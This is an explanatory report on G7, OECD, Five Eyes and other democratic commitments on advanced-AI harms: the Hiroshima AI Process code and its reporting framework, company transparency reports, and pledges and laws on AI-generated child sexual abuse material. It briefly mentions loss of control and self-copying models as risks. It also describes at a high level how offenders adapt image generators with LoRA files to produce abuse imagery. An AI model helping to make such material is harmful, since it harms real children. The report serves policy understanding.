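# What the G7 and other groups of democracies have committed to on harms from advanced AI

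## What are these forums, and what counts as a commitment?

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal forum of seven wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. Since 2023, the G7 and several other groups of mostly democratic governments have made public promises about harms from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The promises concern AI-generated sexual images of children, cyberattacks that AI makes easier, AI that helps people build weapons, and the chance that people lose control of an AI system. Most are political promises that no court can enforce. Their value depends on who agreed to them and how precisely the governments worded them.

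### The G7 and its presidency

The G7 began as a meeting on economic policy. After the oil crisis of 1973, the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed a summit, and six leaders met at Rambouillet, outside Paris, in November 1975. Canada's leader began attending in 1976 and the president of the European Commission in 1977, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *The G7*. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it over Crimea. *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder from the US think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the EU as a "nonenumerated" member: the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission take part, but the EU does not count towards the seven and never chairs the group.

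The G7 has no charter, no permanent secretariat and, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), no legal existence. The country holding the presidency therefore provides the staff and money. It also sets the agenda, organises the meetings and decides which outsiders to invite. The presidency lasts from January to December and rotates in a fixed order: France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada. France held it in 2026 and the United States takes over in 2027.

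The attention a subject gets can therefore change with each year's presidency. Japan used its 2023 presidency to launch the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's main project on the conduct of AI developers. Canada, in 2025, emphasized getting businesses, especially small ones, to adopt AI. France chose global economic imbalances as its priority for 2026 and also pushed hard on children's safety online. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, estimated that digital matters made up 47% of all commitments in the 2025 leaders' declarations, after years of growth, and that the share fell in 2026. Bitter attributed the fall to the number of other commitments and to wars and economic trouble, and judged the 2026 digital commitments stronger in substance. A new host doesn't have to continue its predecessor's projects, but Italy and Canada both carried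 Japan's Hiroshima process forward.

Below the leaders, the work is divided into tracks, each under one kind of minister. France set up seven for 2026 (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs), with almost 60 working groups among them. AI falls under more than one track. The security of advanced models alone involves four existing G7 channels, spread across digital, finance and foreign ministries and national cybersecurity agencies, according to a Japanese news report on the digital ministers' online meeting of 20 October 2026 (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*).

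### How the members agree on a text

Each leader has a personal envoy, called a sherpa, who negotiates before the summit. In 2026 the sherpas met at Versailles in January and at Aix-en-Provence in March, and the leaders met at Évian in June, according to the calendar in the G7 Research Group's *The Road to France's 2026 G7 Evian Summit*. Ministers and their officials negotiate in the same way within each track. The G7 has no rules of procedure and usually decides by consensus, according to G7G20 Documents' *About G7*. In practice, one unwilling member can get a sentence softened or removed.

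The members do not always reach consensus. According to the German Environment Ministry's *The G7 Group*, they agreed on terrorism, trade and food security at the 2017 summit in Taormina but could not take a joint position on climate. The other members took the unusual step of singling out the United States in the final communiqué, the long document that traditionally closes a summit and covers all its topics.

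Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, tried to avoid a repeat in 2025. According to The Logic's *Trump-less G7 summit produces consensus on AI, quantum and critical minerals*, he asked the leaders for short statements on single subjects because a dispute over Ukraine could have blocked a document covering everything. France ended up with the same format, and neither summit produced a final communiqué. The format lets governments that disagree about Russia still publish a statement on children and chatbots, but it doesn't help when they disagree about AI itself. Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reported that months of negotiation on the digital ministers' declaration of May 2026 brought progress on children's safety but only a passing mention of the energy that AI consumes.

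Omissions from a G7 text are therefore hard to interpret. Nobody may have raised the subject, or six members may have wanted a sentence on it and the seventh refused.

### Five kinds of text

The documents differ in how much agreement stands behind them. The table runs from the most to the least.

| Kind of text | Whose agreement it needs | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statement | Every member's leader | Leaders' Call on a Safer Digital Space for Minors, 17 June |
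| Ministerial declaration | Every member's minister in that track | Declaration on Digital & Technology, 29 May |
| Principles annexed to a declaration, or issued beside it | The same ministers | Common Set of Principles on minors online, 29 May |
| Chair's statement | The presidency alone | Statement on the security of frontier models, 20 October |
| Open declaration | Only those who choose to sign | Paris call for AI safety and security, 9 November |

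Leaders outrank ministers and can assign them work. The Leaders' Call, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, shows the usual sequence. Digital ministers adopted principles on children's safety in May. In June the leaders welcomed those principles and asked the ministers to assess progress by the end of the year. The ministers returned to the subject in October.

Principles require the same agreement among governments as the declaration they accompany, but they tend to commit governments to less. The G7 ministers described their May 2026 principles as a guide to their "ongoing responses", which leaves each government to decide what to do. The accompanying declaration, from the G7 (2026) digital ministers, expresses different degrees of approval. The ministers "support" the principles on minors, "commend" the revised reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, and only "note", meaning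 acknowledge the existence of, the French presidency's policy paper on AI agents.

A chair's statement is harder to weigh. The Global Summitry Project's *G7 Canada 2025, Kananaskis Summit* explains that the chair's summary of a summit does not need the members' agreement. Yet Kirton (2025), in *The Significant Performance of the G7's 2025 Kananaskis Summit*, lists that year's chair's summary among texts that all the members, including the United States, had agreed. The label therefore guarantees only the presidency's own support. The presidency may have cleared every line with the other members, or it may have written the text before anyone arrived. The French G7 Presidency drafted *G7 France* (2026), a communiqué on education and children's safety online, before the education ministers met on 19 May, though the text recounts in the past tense what they had done. Such a text is good evidence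 of what the host wanted, but not of what the other members agreed to.

Open declarations don't need consensus, so their drafters can be bolder. But anyone who dislikes the wording stays away, which leaves a patchy list of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as the governments behind the Paris call when it appeared in November 2026. Only Canada and France are in the G7. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, also signed, as did four representatives of civil society.

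### Four other forums

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), based in Paris, brings together about forty mostly rich democracies. It gathers data, compares policies and issues recommendations, which are not legally binding. Its 2019 AI principles are one such recommendation. The OECD also provides some of the staff support that the G7 lacks, including for the Hiroshima reporting framework.

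The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. It includes the European Court of Human Rights. It also drafts treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. Some of these treaties are open to countries outside Europe.

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which have shared intelligence since the early Cold War. Their cybersecurity agencies often publish joint advice to companies and public bodies. The partnership cannot make law, and its influence comes from its agencies' knowledge.

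The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government bodies that test AI models. It started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members compare methods and run tests together. The network has no authority over AI companies.

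### Why "democratic" is a loose label

The French Foreign Ministry lists democracy and respect for human rights among the values that G7 members share. That is a fair description of the seven members, but it fits less well when guest countries take part. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea all supported the Leaders' Call on minors in June 2026, and Egypt is an authoritarian state. The same five countries attended the October meeting of digital ministers, but only for the item on children. France limited the discussion of advanced models to the G7 and the OECD.

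The label "democratic" fits open declarations even less well, because it describes the states that start them much better than it describes everyone who signs. Bahrain, where the king appoints the government, signed the Paris call. Two months earlier, the leaders of Norway and Finland had headed the signatures on another text, published in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its first 22 signatories included ministers from Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates and the president of Kazakhstan, alongside the leaders of Germany, Canada and Australia. It stayed open to leaders of any other country. This openness is sensible because models and their effects cross borders whatever the form of government.

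### The harms in question

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of the sexual abuse of children, including material made or altered with AI, even if no camera recorded any abuse. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual images that someone shares or fabricates without the consent of the person shown, who may be an adult. In the Leaders' Call, G7 leaders commit to prohibiting CSAM itself, but for NCII they mention only "criminal activity" related to it. The scope of the NCII commitment therefore depends on what each country has already made a crime.

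A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier in 2024 had fallen well behind by 2026, so a promise about frontier models covers different systems each year even if nobody amends it.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or materials. Signatories of the Paris call use the full abbreviation. In May 2026, the G7 digital ministers named chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, but not nuclear ones. The October chair's statement lists the same three. Such small differences are easy to miss, but they change what a government has said.

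Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. It differs from misuse, where the system does what a malicious person wants. The May declaration covers misuse, design flaws and security weaknesses, but does not mention loss of control. According to 春夏冬, the October chair's statement does use the term, in connection with unintended behaviour by models. The G7's vocabulary therefore changed within five months, though a chair's statement needs only the presidency's consent.

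### Political promises and treaty duties

A state that ratifies a treaty, meaning that it completes its own procedure for accepting it, has a duty under international law to carry it out and answers to the other parties for a breach. A political commitment creates no such duty. The German Health Ministry's *The Group of Seven* classes G7 decisions as political commitments, but notes that they carry considerable political weight because of the members' combined power. Governments have practical reasons to prefer this weaker form. Officials can settle a declaration within months, while a treaty often takes years to negotiate. A declaration also needs no ratification, which in the United States usually means a two-thirds vote of the Senate. It leaves room for national differences too, so the leaders could all make their June 2026 promise on CSAM "in accordance with national circumstances and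 legal frameworks" without first reconciling their criminal codes. However, a government can abandon a political commitment without breaking any law. The main penalty is embarrassment, and the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto adds to it by scoring how far each member has complied.

### How to read a commitment

Five questions bring out most of what a sentence in one of these texts is worth: who promises, what act, by when, with what qualifier, and who checks. Take an invented example:

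> Members will, where appropriate, test new chatbots for weapons advice by June 2028.

The members make the promise, so the obligation falls on governments, not companies. They promise to test, which is concrete enough that an outsider could find out whether they did. But they promise nothing more, so a government could find that a chatbot explains how to make nerve gas, tell nobody, leave it on the market and still keep its word. The date is clear, but the qualifier "where appropriate" seriously weakens the commitment, because each government may decide for itself that a test was not appropriate. Nobody checks whether the members have kept their promise.

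Small edits to the wording would change the answers considerably. Without "where appropriate", a member that ran no tests by June 2028 would clearly have failed. A duty to publish the results would let journalists and researchers check compliance, even without an inspector. If the members only "encouraged" developers to test, publishing the commitment would be enough to meet it.

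## What does the Hiroshima AI Process ask of AI developers?

In the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 governments set out what companies developing advanced AI should do, and each company decides whether to follow. The leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, as chatbots and image generators were spreading fast. Later that year they welcomed two documents for organisations developing advanced AI, a set of guiding principles and a longer code of conduct. Digital ministers endorsed the full package on 1 December 2023, with the principles widened to cover everyone who designs, deploys or uses such systems. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first AI policy package of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed.

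The code of conduct is the part of the Hiroshima Process that matters most for the harms covered here. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls on developers to take eleven actions "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". The code is voluntary and has no deadlines, and each country may apply it in its own way.

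### The eleven actions

**Before and at release.** Action 1 is the longest. Developers should identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, using their own staff and independent outsiders. One method is red teaming, in which testers play the attacker and try to make a system do harm. The tests should take place in secure environments and at several points, especially before release. The G7 lists the risks that developers should look for:

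- help with designing, acquiring or using CBRN weapons, including by non-state groups;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- dangers to health and safety, including control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
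- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, industry or community.

This is a good list for 2023, and the item on self-copying models was ahead of most government texts. The commitment is weaker, because developers only "commit to devote attention" to these risks "as appropriate". They should also reduce the risks they find, but the G7 set no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. The preamble comes closest by stating that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but the code does not define "substantial".

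Three other actions belong to this stage. Under Action 3, developers should publish a report with every significant new release, covering the system's abilities and limits, the safety evaluations and the results of red teaming. Action 5 covers written risk policies and staff training. Under Action 11, developers should manage the quality of the data that go into a model and protect personal information and intellectual property.

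Under Action 2, the G7 asks developers to watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after they release a system. It encourages them to keep records of incidents and to pay outsiders who find flaws. Under Action 4, it asks them to share information with other developers, governments, researchers and the public, including on dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Action 4 names no authority that must receive incident reports and sets no deadline, so a company could wait a year to report an incident and still claim to follow it.

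**Security.** Action 6 covers computer security, physical security and threats from insiders. It is mainly meant to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Under Action 7, developers should, "where technically feasible", mark AI-generated content, for example with watermarks, and try to offer tools that let people check whether a particular system made it. Under Action 10, they should help write and adopt international technical standards, including for watermarking and testing.

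**Research.** Action 8 is to prioritize research on safety and security, and Action 9 is to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change, health and education.

The table shows where the harms in question come up.

| Harm | Where the code names it | Other actions that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Action 1 | 2 (misuse), 4 (sharing information on dangerous capabilities), 6 (theft of weights) |
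| Cyberattacks | Action 1 | 2, 4 and 6 |
| Child sexual abuse material | Nowhere; Action 8 lists protecting children as a research priority | 2 (misuse), 7 (marking AI content), 11 (training data) |
| Loss of control | Not by that name; Action 1 includes self-copying models | 4 (unintended capabilities) |

The obvious gap in the Hiroshima Process is child abuse material. Even Action 11 deals with data quality mainly as a way to reduce bias, so a developer could follow it without searching its training images for such material.

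### How a company files a report

The governments promised in the code to find a way to monitor whether companies followed it. Italy took this up in 2024. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7's digital working group turned to the OECD, which tried out a questionnaire that year. The reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025.

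1. **An organisation checks that it may take part.** It must be based in an OECD country, in a member of the related Global Partnership on AI, or in another country that adheres to the OECD's AI principles, according to Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Companies that only use AI may report alongside those that build it.
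2. **It fills in a form.** The seven sections cover risk evaluation, risk management and security, public transparency, internal governance, content provenance, safety research, and wider social benefit. The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* estimates three to four hours for the whole thing, depending on how easily staff can gather the information.
3. **It attests that the answers are true** to the best of its knowledge.
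4. **OECD staff make three checks.** They confirm that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they do not assess the substance.
5. **The OECD publishes the report in full** and lists the organisation under the "HAIP brand", short for Hiroshima AI Process. The organisation should report again every twelve months.

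The pilot rules allow the OECD to delist an organisation that gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. Since OECD staff do not examine the substance of the reports, they would probably learn of a false answer only from a journalist, a competitor or a whistleblower. The OECD also warns that a listing neither endorses an organisation nor certifies that it complies with the code.

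### What version 2.0 changed

The first questionnaire consisted mostly of open questions. On 28 May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a simpler version 2.0, aimed especially at smaller firms, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It keeps the same seven sections, but respondents now say whether they develop models, build applications or deploy them, and questions are marked by the roles they suit. Most questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation.

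The two versions of the reporting framework differ most clearly on dangerous capabilities. The first, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, required companies to explain in their own words how they classified "unreasonable risks". The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has a box for companies that set capability thresholds above which they require extra safeguards, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks or dangerous autonomy. Those companies must then explain the thresholds in writing, and a note refers them to the pledges that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Internal and independent red teaming have separate boxes, and companies must state whether any national AI safety institute was involved. New questions on AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with some autonomy,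 include whether a person can interrupt them.

There is still no question specifically about child sexual abuse material, but non-consensual intimate imagery appears as an example in a question about copyright.

### Who has reported

The first batch of reports, published in April 2025, came from nineteen organisations, and six more organisations followed by the end of that year. On 2 October 2026, the OECD published 31 reports under version 2.0. 春夏冬 pointed out that seven were Japanese, as in April 2025, so all the growth came from outside Japan. Among the seven on the OECD's list, Hitachi and Ubie had replaced SoftBank and Preferred Networks. France went from no reports in the first round to nine in October, after the launch in Paris. No organisation based in Britain or Italy appears in either round, although Italy's presidency oversaw the framework's creation. Four small organisations reported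 in November, bringing the version 2.0 total to 35.

When the OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework, more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it. At the end of November 2026, fewer than half of them were listed as having submitted a report.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft reported in both rounds. Google reported in the first and appears to have reported in the second. Amazon filed a report in October 2025 and pledged a new one, but had not published it by 30 November 2026. Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral have no report in either round, though Mistral pledged one.

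A missing report is only limited evidence of poor safety, since a company may have little to show or may see no benefit in filling in another form. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), compiled by an advocacy group with outside reviewers, gave failing grades to xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek, none of which has reported. (DeepSeek is probably ineligible, because China is outside the OECD and does not adhere to its AI principles.) But the same index ranked Meta, which has not reported either, fourth.

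### What one report reveals about misuse testing

A reader who wants to know how well OpenAI tests its models for misuse could consult OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), one of the fuller reports from the first round.

OpenAI describes its methods in some detail. It tests for chemical, biological and cyber capabilities and for the ability to act autonomously. It classes some models as "High" capability, which need sufficient safeguards before release. A model classed as "Critical" would need them before further development. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, more than 100 outside testers working in 45 languages had access to early versions for several months. OpenAI also names outside bodies that tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and two private evaluators, METR and Apollo. Naming them is useful because any of them could contradict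 a false claim.

OpenAI discloses more about child abuse material than the form requires. It removes such material from training data, runs a detection tool over every image that users upload or generate, and compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known material. It reports confirmed cases to the authorities.

Readers cannot tell from these answers whether OpenAI's measures work. OpenAI does not give the share of attacks that got through, the scores on its biological or cyber tests, or the number of abusive images its detection tool misses. It also does not describe a case where bad results delayed a release. For evaluation results, it refers readers to its system cards, the technical documents it publishes with major models. Anyone who wants to compare OpenAI with another developer must therefore gather the evidence from outside the OECD's site.

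Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much less detailed. Anthropic answered the same question about testing by referring to a section of its website. That page, *Voluntary Commitments*, describes in general terms techniques the company "may employ", including regular evaluations and internal and external red teaming. Anthropic can edit the page at any time, so the filed report does not preserve what the company was promising in April 2025. Yet the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best overall grade of any company, partly for its transparency. A developer can file a poor report with the OECD and still publish a great deal elsewhere.

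### What studies of the reports found

The OECD's own analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025), examined the first 20 submissions. In its summary, the OECD (2025) reported that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. This finding is based on the companies' own descriptions of what they do. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, observed that the reports varied widely, which he attributed partly to the unstructured form. He also noted that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on their practices.

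Bogen and colleagues went further, reading 24 submissions, gathering 110 survey responses and interviewing people who had designed the framework or worked for developers and deployers. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed those with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on specific models. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned, and they rarely gave figures such as error rates. The researchers also found that companies under intense public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than others, despite having the means to give more, and relied on documents they had already published.

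The strongest part of that study is its reading of the submissions. The survey is weaker because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Brookings discloses that its donors include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had filed reports.

### Are unchecked reports worth having?

The case against the reporting process is that a company writes its own account, nobody tests it, and the company still gets its logo on an OECD page. Bogen and colleagues warn that both observers and participants may come to see the reports as a compliance chore or a public relations exercise. Companies also have reasons to keep the process as it is. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations, and their proposal to rank or score the reports met with objections, according to Bogen and colleagues.

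Participants in the Hiroshima AI Process provide comparable information on their practices, according to an OECD release carried by IT-Online. That was hardly true of the first round, when one company described a model and the next described its ethics committee. Version 2.0 makes the claim more plausible, but with some loss of depth. For example, companies tick the same box for independent red teaming whether they had a week of outside testing or a six-month trial, and readers can see the difference only in the written answer.

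The argument that the framework creates a shared vocabulary is better. The OECD's form defines red teaming, AI agents and model developers, and refers to the same technical standards in every country. Officials in Ottawa and Tokyo can therefore read two companies' reports and know that the companies mean roughly the same thing. The G7 digital ministers valued the framework for this in May 2026, when they called it a key platform for bringing approaches to risk assessment and reporting closer together. But a shared vocabulary is more useful to a regulator that can demand the evidence behind an answer, as the European Commission can under the EU's AI Act and nobody can under the Hiroshima process.

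Companies could narrow the gap with little effort by stating which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who checked them, when, and with what result, as Bogen and colleagues recommend. The OECD did not add a question about this to version 2.0. Its question about national safety institutes helps a little, because an institute would know whether a company's answer was true.

### Friends, partners and the Action Plan

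Japan has also tried to spread the process beyond the G7. The Friends Group, started in May 2024, is a voluntary group of governments that support the spirit of the process. By August 2026 it included 69 countries and the EU, according to 春夏冬. A Partners' Community of companies and international organisations supports its work and had 52 members in October 2026. The chair's statement from the G7 digital ministers' meeting that month listed the reporting framework among existing work that members could draw on for frontier models.

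The Friends Group met in Tokyo in March 2026 and issued an Action Plan for the following year. Japan's communications ministry describes the actions as voluntary in its *「広島AIプロセス・フレンズグループ アクションプラン2026」の概要*. They include workshops on the reporting framework, seminars on AI governance with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and a study of how the framework fits with national rules. None of them obliges a developer to do anything. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose organisations were not eligible for the reporting framework.

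## What have democracies promised about AI-generated child sexual abuse material?

The Hiroshima code of conduct does not name child sexual abuse material among its risks, but since 2020 the Five Eyes countries, the G7's ministers and leaders, and a British-led coalition have issued five texts that bear on it. In all five, governments ask companies to do more than the governments themselves promise to do.

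### How much of it is there?

The most widely quoted figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that is legally permitted to view this material and finds it so that websites can remove it. Its analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. The count covers only still images, and most of the children shown looked between 7 and 13, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which relayed a report in The Guardian.

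The number of AI-generated videos grew much faster in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) records 3,443 that year, up from 13 the year before. Analysts put 65% of them in Category A, the most severe class under UK law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Campaigners often cite the increase of 26,385%. That figure is accurate, but because it starts from only 13 videos, it mostly shows that the tools became good enough to make realistic video in 2025.

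The number of still images has fluctuated. Images and videos together came to 8,029 in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the charity counted the same way in both years, still images fell by about a third, from about 7,000 to roughly 4,600, while videos rose sharply. Still images then rose steeply in the first half of 2026, but from a low count in 2025.

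These figures show what analysts found and confirmed, which depends partly on where they looked and how hard, rather than how much material exists. They also don't count children. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* says that some creators make large sets showing the same child, so one offender can move the total. AI material is still a small part of the whole problem. The charity dealt with 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). A single report can cover many images, so dividing the AI figures by this total would give a meaningless percentage.

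Children are also reporting more of these images. Report Remove, a British helpline, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* notes that some of these fakes may involve ordinary photo editing. Taylor, a criminology student, writes in *Securing safe online spaces for minors*, an article for the University of Sheffield, that people used AI to exploit images of 1.2 million children in 11 countries. UNICEF, INTERPOL and the campaign network ECPAT produced that figure from surveys of children, so it estimates the number of victims and can't be compared with a count of images.

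Offenders can adapt an existing image generator with a small add-on file called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes what the model produces. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, 20 to 30 pictures of a child and 15 minutes on an ordinary computer can be enough to reproduce that child's likeness. In December 2025, its analysts examined one dark-web forum that offered 202 such models, some of them trained on images of identified abuse victims. Because the files work offline, no platform sees the images as they are made, so commitments about what platforms will do address only part of the problem.

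### The first promises, 2020 to 2023

The oldest text, the Voluntary Principles to Counter Online Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse, predates good image generators. The Five Eyes governments published these eleven principles for technology companies in March 2020, after consulting six firms, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Under the principles, companies should seek to keep known abuse images off their services, identify new ones, report them to the authorities, and act against grooming and livestreamed abuse. Most of the principles use the words "seek to", so a company can meet them by trying, even if it fails. They apply regardless of how an image was made, so they can cover AI-generated material without amendment.

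G7 interior ministers adopted an action plan against child sexual exploitation in September 2021. The G7 digital ministers later described the plan as voluntary and said it encourages companies, at a minimum, to endorse the 2020 principles. By adopting it, France, Germany, Italy and Japan backed a standard that the Five Eyes had written, without making it stricter.

The first joint text specifically about AI followed in October 2023, in the same week as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Britain's Home Office organised a joint statement on child sexual abuse in the age of AI. The governments of the United States, Germany and Australia, among others, signed it, as did TikTok, Snapchat and Stability AI. The signatories promised to work together on the problem but set no tests or deadlines. Stability AI's signature mattered most because the company makes Stable Diffusion, an image generator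 that anyone can download and adapt.

### What the ministers agreed in May 2026

Of the seven principles that G7 digital ministers adopted in Paris on 29 May 2026, only Principle 3 is mainly about sexual abuse material. Its central sentence states that the creation and distribution of such material "must be prevented", consistent with members' "current applicable legal obligations". Most of the other principles concern age checks, default settings, parental controls, screen time and education.

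That sentence has a strong verb but leaves out who should act, which could be police, platforms, AI developers or all of them. The word "current" also means that a government that wants to change nothing can truthfully say it already meets its obligations.

The ministers do say that the response should include AI-generated material, and they want help for victims and properly equipped investigators. They also recall that the 2021 action plan encouraged companies to endorse the 2020 principles. In *Gen Z and Gen AI*, a commentary for the G7 Research Group, Warren (2026) interprets this as a call on the AI industry to endorse the principles, but the ministers' words, read literally, only describe what the earlier plan did.

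Two other principles are partly relevant. Under Principle 6, digital services should keep assessing and reducing risks to minors and offer ways to report harm that children can use. Under Principle 5, users should be able to recognise synthetic content and find out where it came from. The ministers mention neither tools built to generate abuse images nor the testing of models before release.

Their own commitments, at the end of the document, are modest. They will encourage cooperation between governments and set common research priorities, while each jurisdiction may take its own approach. They call on the companies to turn the principles into action.

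Ministers presented the result more boldly. The UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online* describes it as part of the G7's strongest collective commitments so far. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, said it would leave platforms "no choice but to change their way of working", the Canadian news channel CP24 reported. The text alone does not force platforms to change. Adnkronos' *G7 Adopts Common Principles to Protect Minors over Internet Use* says the principles will serve as a basis for stricter requirements. That is more plausible, because a minister who wants a tougher law at home can now tell parliament that six other governments agree with its aim.

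### What the leaders added in June

The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), issued at Évian on 17 June, uses firmer language. The leaders call the prohibition of abuse material "a non-negotiable principle in the development and deployment of artificial intelligence systems", which extends it to companies that build models as well as those that host images. They also state that digital service providers "must implement effective detection and removal measures on their platforms". This is the document's only "must" addressed to companies. Elsewhere, the leaders say that providers "should" act or call it "important" that they do.

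This "must" has no legal force, and the leaders don't define "effective". They don't specify what share of images a company should catch or how quickly it should remove them, and they set no penalty. A platform that removed half the reported images after a week could call its measures effective without contradicting the text.

The governments themselves say they "remain strongly committed to prohibiting" the generation, manipulation and distribution of abuse material, "in accordance with national circumstances and legal frameworks". The word "remain" suggests that they already do this. The qualifier about national circumstances fits oddly with the word "non-negotiable", because it lets each country decide what it bans.

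The leaders did not list possession, although the ministers had stated three weeks earlier that creation, possession and distribution were all illegal across the G7. The leaders may have been less thorough, but the omission may instead reflect American law, as discussed below.

Beyond the ban, the leaders promise to support research on how digital services and AI affect children. Their requests to companies are more detailed. They ask chatbot providers to switch on safety settings for children by default, with parental controls and age checks, "in a timely manner". They also ask platforms to develop age checks that protect privacy. They support industry's work on identifying synthetic content but do not require anyone to label it.

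Five guest countries, Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea, backed the call. The Japanese government's provisional translation of the G7 text, *青少年のためのより安全なデジタル空間に関する首脳による呼びかけ*, lists only Egypt, Kenya and South Korea, so Brazil and India probably joined late. With the guests included, the countries supporting the call have a far larger population than the G7 alone.

### What "national circumstances" covers

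The qualifier matters because the members' laws differ on almost every point that AI raises. The table shows the law in 2026 unless a cell gives another date.

| Question | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are wholly synthetic images illegal? | Making or distributing them is, if they are obscene; private possession may be protected | Yes, however someone made them | Realistic ones are, but states may exempt some private use | The child pornography law protects real children; obscenity law may apply |
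| Is there an offence for tools built to make them? | No specific federal offence (March) | Yes, with up to five years in prison | Under negotiation (March) | No specific offence (2025) |
| May developers test models for this harm? | No special federal defence (2025) | Government proposed a defence for authorised testers (November 2025) | Depends on national law | No special rule (2025) |
| How fast must platforms remove images? | 48 hours after a valid request, for intimate images of real people | "Swiftly" | "Expeditiously" | Large platforms should answer a victim's request in about a week |

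**Wholly synthetic images.** In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated child pornography, partly because making it involved no real child. According to the Internet Watch Foundation, prosecutors can now use the laws on child sexual abuse material if an AI image shows a real child, but must rely on obscenity law, which is narrower, if the child is invented. A federal district court has since ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, though not its production. The US government therefore could not easily have promised to prohibit possession in every case, which may be why the leaders didn't mention possession.

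British law makes no such distinction. EU law is in between. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images of children who don't exist, but it lets member states exempt someone who makes such an image for purely private use, provided that no abuse images of real children were used to make it and there is no risk of it spreading. The first condition is hard to check for AI-generated images, since the user may not know what pictures the developer trained the model on. Japan's child pornography law covers only real children, so prosecutors have to use the general ban on obscene material when the child is wholly invented.

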